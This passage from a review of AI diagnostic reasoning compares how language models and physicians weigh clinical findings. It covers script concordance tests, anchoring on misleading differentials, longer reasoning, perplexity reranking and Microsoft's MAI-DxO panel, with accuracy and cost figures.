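Across the four models, first choices were right 24 times and final diagnoses 57 times. Most of the improvement came from naming diseases that weren't on the models' original lists. Those lists included the right disease only 33 times, so at least 24 of the 57 right final diagnoses were new, and at most nine came from moving the disease up from second or third place.

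The models also often abandoned their initial lists of diagnoses when the test results suggested something else, even though the prompt told them to base the final diagnosis on those lists. This fits the PrIME-LLM results.

The other 28 patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease. Models ranked COPD first whenever they listed it, so there was little left to improve. Leftdoctor, a medical model, did worse after the test results were added, with 23 right diagnoses instead of 25.

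Wang and colleagues also classified the errors behind the 55 wrong final diagnoses in cases of the rare disease. In 21 of the 61 errors, the most common type, the model neglected negative evidence, such as a normal laboratory result that made its diagnosis less likely. In nine others, the model recognized clues to the rare disease but chose a more common one. Leftdoctor made ten of these 21 errors with negative evidence, so the pattern may not hold for better models. The raters also had to rely on each model's written reasoning, which may not show how it reached its answer.

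### How far a finding should shift a judgment

A script concordance test measures more directly how a reader weighs a finding. Each question describes a patient and suggests a diagnosis or a treatment, then adds one piece of information. The reader rates how much the new information strengthens or weakens the case for the suggestion, usually on a scale from −2 to +2.

There is no single right answer. In the usual scoring method, a panel of experts answers the same questions. The panel's most popular answer to each question earns full credit, and the others earn credit in proportion to how many experts chose them. If six experts answer −1, three answer −2 and one answers 0, those answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points.

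McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 of these questions from ten sets, nine of them previously unreleased, which makes memorized answers unlikely. Their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, compares four models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. *NEJM AI* published an expanded version with ten models in 2025. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives these scores from it:

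| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The models matched or beat students on several of the ten sets but didn't reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. They chose the ends of the scale too often and too rarely answered that the new information made no difference. In the chest pain example, this error would mean treating a modest clue as decisive and reversing a correct ordering of the diagnoses.

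This is some of the best evidence that models weigh findings worse than experienced physicians do. A serious limitation is that answers are scored against expert opinion, which can be wrong. In the probability experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, for several tests, clinicians badly overestimated the probability of disease after a positive result, and o1-preview was closer to the truth on some of them. If a panel shares such an error, a correct answer from a model would lose points. Physicians also have an advantage because they are scored on agreement with other physicians.

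The test is also narrower than a diagnosis because it presents one suggestion at a time, so a reader never has to rank competing ones. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* calls it a deliberately constrained proxy, useful as supporting evidence about how models update their beliefs.

Large shifts in confidence aren't always a bad sign. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, models whose confidence changed more as they gathered information, in either direction, tended to gain more accuracy. Those models were responding to a series of findings, some of which presumably justified a large change, whereas a script concordance question often adds a finding that justifies only a small one.

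### Misleading suggestions and longer reasoning

Anchoring means staying too close to an early suggestion. Lopez and colleagues tested it with 61 NEJM cases and 21 configurations of eight models. Each model diagnosed a case alone, then again after seeing a clinician's differential and plan, with instructions to do its own analysis. The differential either came from an expert and included the right diagnosis, or was misleading and left it out.

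The misleading list lowered coverage by 5.4 points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. It also significantly reduced top-1 accuracy in 13 of the 21 configurations. Nothing about the patient had changed, so a model that weighed the evidence independently should have kept the right diagnosis once it had listed it. Gemini 3 Pro came close to this, losing almost no coverage.

The expert's list raised coverage by 20.4 points on average and top-1 accuracy in every configuration. This is weak evidence of how well the models choose, because they could gain just by copying. They clearly did some copying, since the share of lists that shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician's rose from 66% to 94%.

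Telling GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash that the clinician was unsure recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading lists and kept the benefit of expert lists. This is a useful precaution when a physician asks for a second opinion, but it only repairs damage that the physician's suggestion caused.

**Longer reasoning** improved the choice even without a clinician's list. GPT-5 ranked the right diagnosis first in 43.9% of cases at its minimal reasoning setting and in 58.0% at the next setting. Its coverage rose much less, from 75.5% to at most about 82.5%.

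The selection rate at the minimal setting was 58% (43.9/75.5). If that rate hadn't changed, coverage of 82.5% would have produced a top-1 accuracy of 48%. Better coverage therefore explains about four of the 14 points gained, and better ranking the other ten. Few experiments separate the two skills this clearly, although 61 cases is a small sample, even with many runs per case.

Longer reasoning doesn't always help. Reasoning for even longer didn't raise GPT-5's top-1 accuracy any further. Qwen3, an open model, also improved by about 14 points with reasoning, but Lopez and colleagues don't describe a similar gain for the Claude or Gemini models. On the script concordance questions, o3 did best, but o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, which also reason at length, did worse than GPT-4o. More reasoning also barely helped GPT-5 on *Radiology's Last Exam*, presumably because thinking longer about a scan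 doesn't help a model that has misread it.

### Physicians' lists as input

Physicians who saw AMIE's list covered more diagnoses but ranked the right one first barely more often than physicians who used search. In *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025), Lam and colleagues passed lists in both directions between physicians and models. They used 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital, published between November 2023 and September 2024. They chose recent cases to reduce the chance that the five models had seen them in training.

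Resident physicians wrote their own differentials, then revised them after seeing the ranked list from o1, the best of the five models. Their accuracy improved and their lists grew slightly longer. The typical position of the right diagnosis stayed about the same, which suggests that o1 mainly helped them think of more diagnoses, much as AMIE did. But average position has the same flaw here as in CPC-Bench, because the right diagnoses that residents added may have hidden an improvement in the position of those they had already listed.

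The researchers also did the reverse and gave the models the residents' lists. A single resident's list sometimes helped a model and sometimes made it worse. A pooled list from several residents consistently raised both coverage and top-1 accuracy.

Part of that benefit must come from pooling. If each physician listed the right diagnosis in 34% of cases, as the unaided physicians did in the AMIE study, and their successes were independent, at least one of three physicians would list it in 71% of cases (1 − 0.66³). The real figure would be lower because physicians tend to miss the same hard cases, but a pooled list will still contain the right diagnosis much more often than one physician's list.

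Pooling may also help with the choice, because a diagnosis that several physicians wrote down independently is more likely to be right. To show that, the researchers would need to check whether the pooled list moved the right diagnosis to the top in cases where the model had already listed it. It would also help to compare the model's answer with a simple count of the residents' votes. With 35 cases, either analysis could detect only a large effect.

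### Scoring each diagnosis against the case

Another idea is to leave the list alone and have a second model rerank it. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (2026) tests this on 392 published cases, using lists that GPT-4, Bard and Llama 2 had written in 2023. The second model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reads the case and measures how predictable the words of each diagnosis are:

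perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*),

where *N* is the number of tokens in the diagnosis and *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token. If a diagnosis has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, its perplexity is 10. A lower score means that the words are less surprising after reading the case.

Right diagnoses did have lower scores in general. On GPT-4's lists, the right diagnosis scored better than the average wrong one in 89% of cases. That is an easy comparison, because a few very surprising wrong diagnoses can push the average up. To be chosen, the right diagnosis has to beat the best of the wrong ones, and it seldom did:

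| Lists written by | Right diagnosis listed | First in the original order | First by perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 340 | 214 | 82 |
| Bard | 269 | 123 | 64 |
| Llama 2 | 214 | 90 | 54 |

Reranking a list by perplexity can't change coverage, so it can affect only the choice. For GPT-4, it would have lowered the selection rate from 63% to 24%, which is still better than choosing at random from a list of ten. The paper therefore advises against using perplexity alone to rerank a list.

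One likely problem is that some phrases are predictable after almost any case report. In one example, the right diagnosis, lung inflammation caused by cancer drugs, had a perplexity of 19.0, and the vague answer "infection" came fairly close at 30.7. The paper suggests adjusting for how predictable each diagnosis is without the case, which would help isolate the effect of the evidence.

However, that correction could create a new problem. Bayes' theorem combines the evidence with how common the disease is, and removing the general predictability of a phrase would also remove any information the model has about how common the disease is. A better scorer would need to use the frequency of the disease rather than the frequency of its name. Qwen2.5-1.5B is also tiny by current standards, so a larger model might do better with the same method.

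### Searching the literature and ordering tests

Buckley and colleagues report that Dr. CaBot, which ran on o3 with an added literature search in this test, scored 81% on CPC-Bench's text tasks, while o3 itself scored 76%. Those tasks include finding the source of a medical claim, which CaBot did 54% of the time and o3 27%. Some of the five-point lead therefore comes from looking up papers, and the total doesn't show whether search improved the diagnosis.

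Five internists, blinded to the source, rated CaBot's written differentials higher than those of the original NEJM experts for overall quality and for the justification of each diagnosis. They identified the source correctly in only 26% of trials. Persuasive justifications could make physicians more willing to accept the model's first choice, even when it is wrong.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO (2025) also decides which evidence to collect. The company's paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turns 304 NEJM conference cases into step-by-step exercises. The diagnostician starts with a short summary, then asks questions and orders tests, each with a price. Another model with the full case supplies the results and makes up plausible ones for tests the case report doesn't mention. When ready, the diagnostician gives one final diagnosis.

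In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays a panel of five physicians. One keeps a list of the leading diagnoses with their probabilities, and another picks the tests that would best distinguish them. To prevent anchoring, a third argues against the current favorite and looks for evidence that contradicts it. The fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks for mistakes.

| Reader | Final diagnosis right | Average cost of tests |
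|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 20% | About $3,000 |
| o3 alone | 79% | About $7,900 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 | 80% | About $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO set for highest accuracy | 85.5% | About $7,200 |

Microsoft's announcement drew attention mostly for the comparison with physicians, which is the weakest part of the study. The physicians were US and UK generalists working on cases that would normally go to specialists, and they couldn't use search engines, textbooks, AI tools or advice from colleagues. In the AMIE study, search alone raised internists' top-1 accuracy from 16% to 24%, so the physicians' 20% in Microsoft's study is about what one would expect from unaided generalists on these cases. It doesn't estimate how often a hospital would reach the right diagnosis.

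The comparison with o3 is more informative because it isolates what the panel adds. In its standard setting, MAI-DxO was only about one point more accurate than o3 alone, but its tests cost about 70% less. At the highest-accuracy setting, it was about seven points more accurate than o3, and its tests cost slightly less. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from the underlying model, and the panel's clearest benefit is avoiding unnecessary tests.

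The seven-point improvement could come from listing or from choosing. A well-chosen test can separate two diagnoses already on the list, as troponin did for the man with chest pain. It can also reveal a disease nobody had considered, as the test results did for many patients with relapsing polychondritis. MAI-DxO keeps a ranked list throughout, so scoring that list before and after each test would show how much of the improvement comes from choosing.
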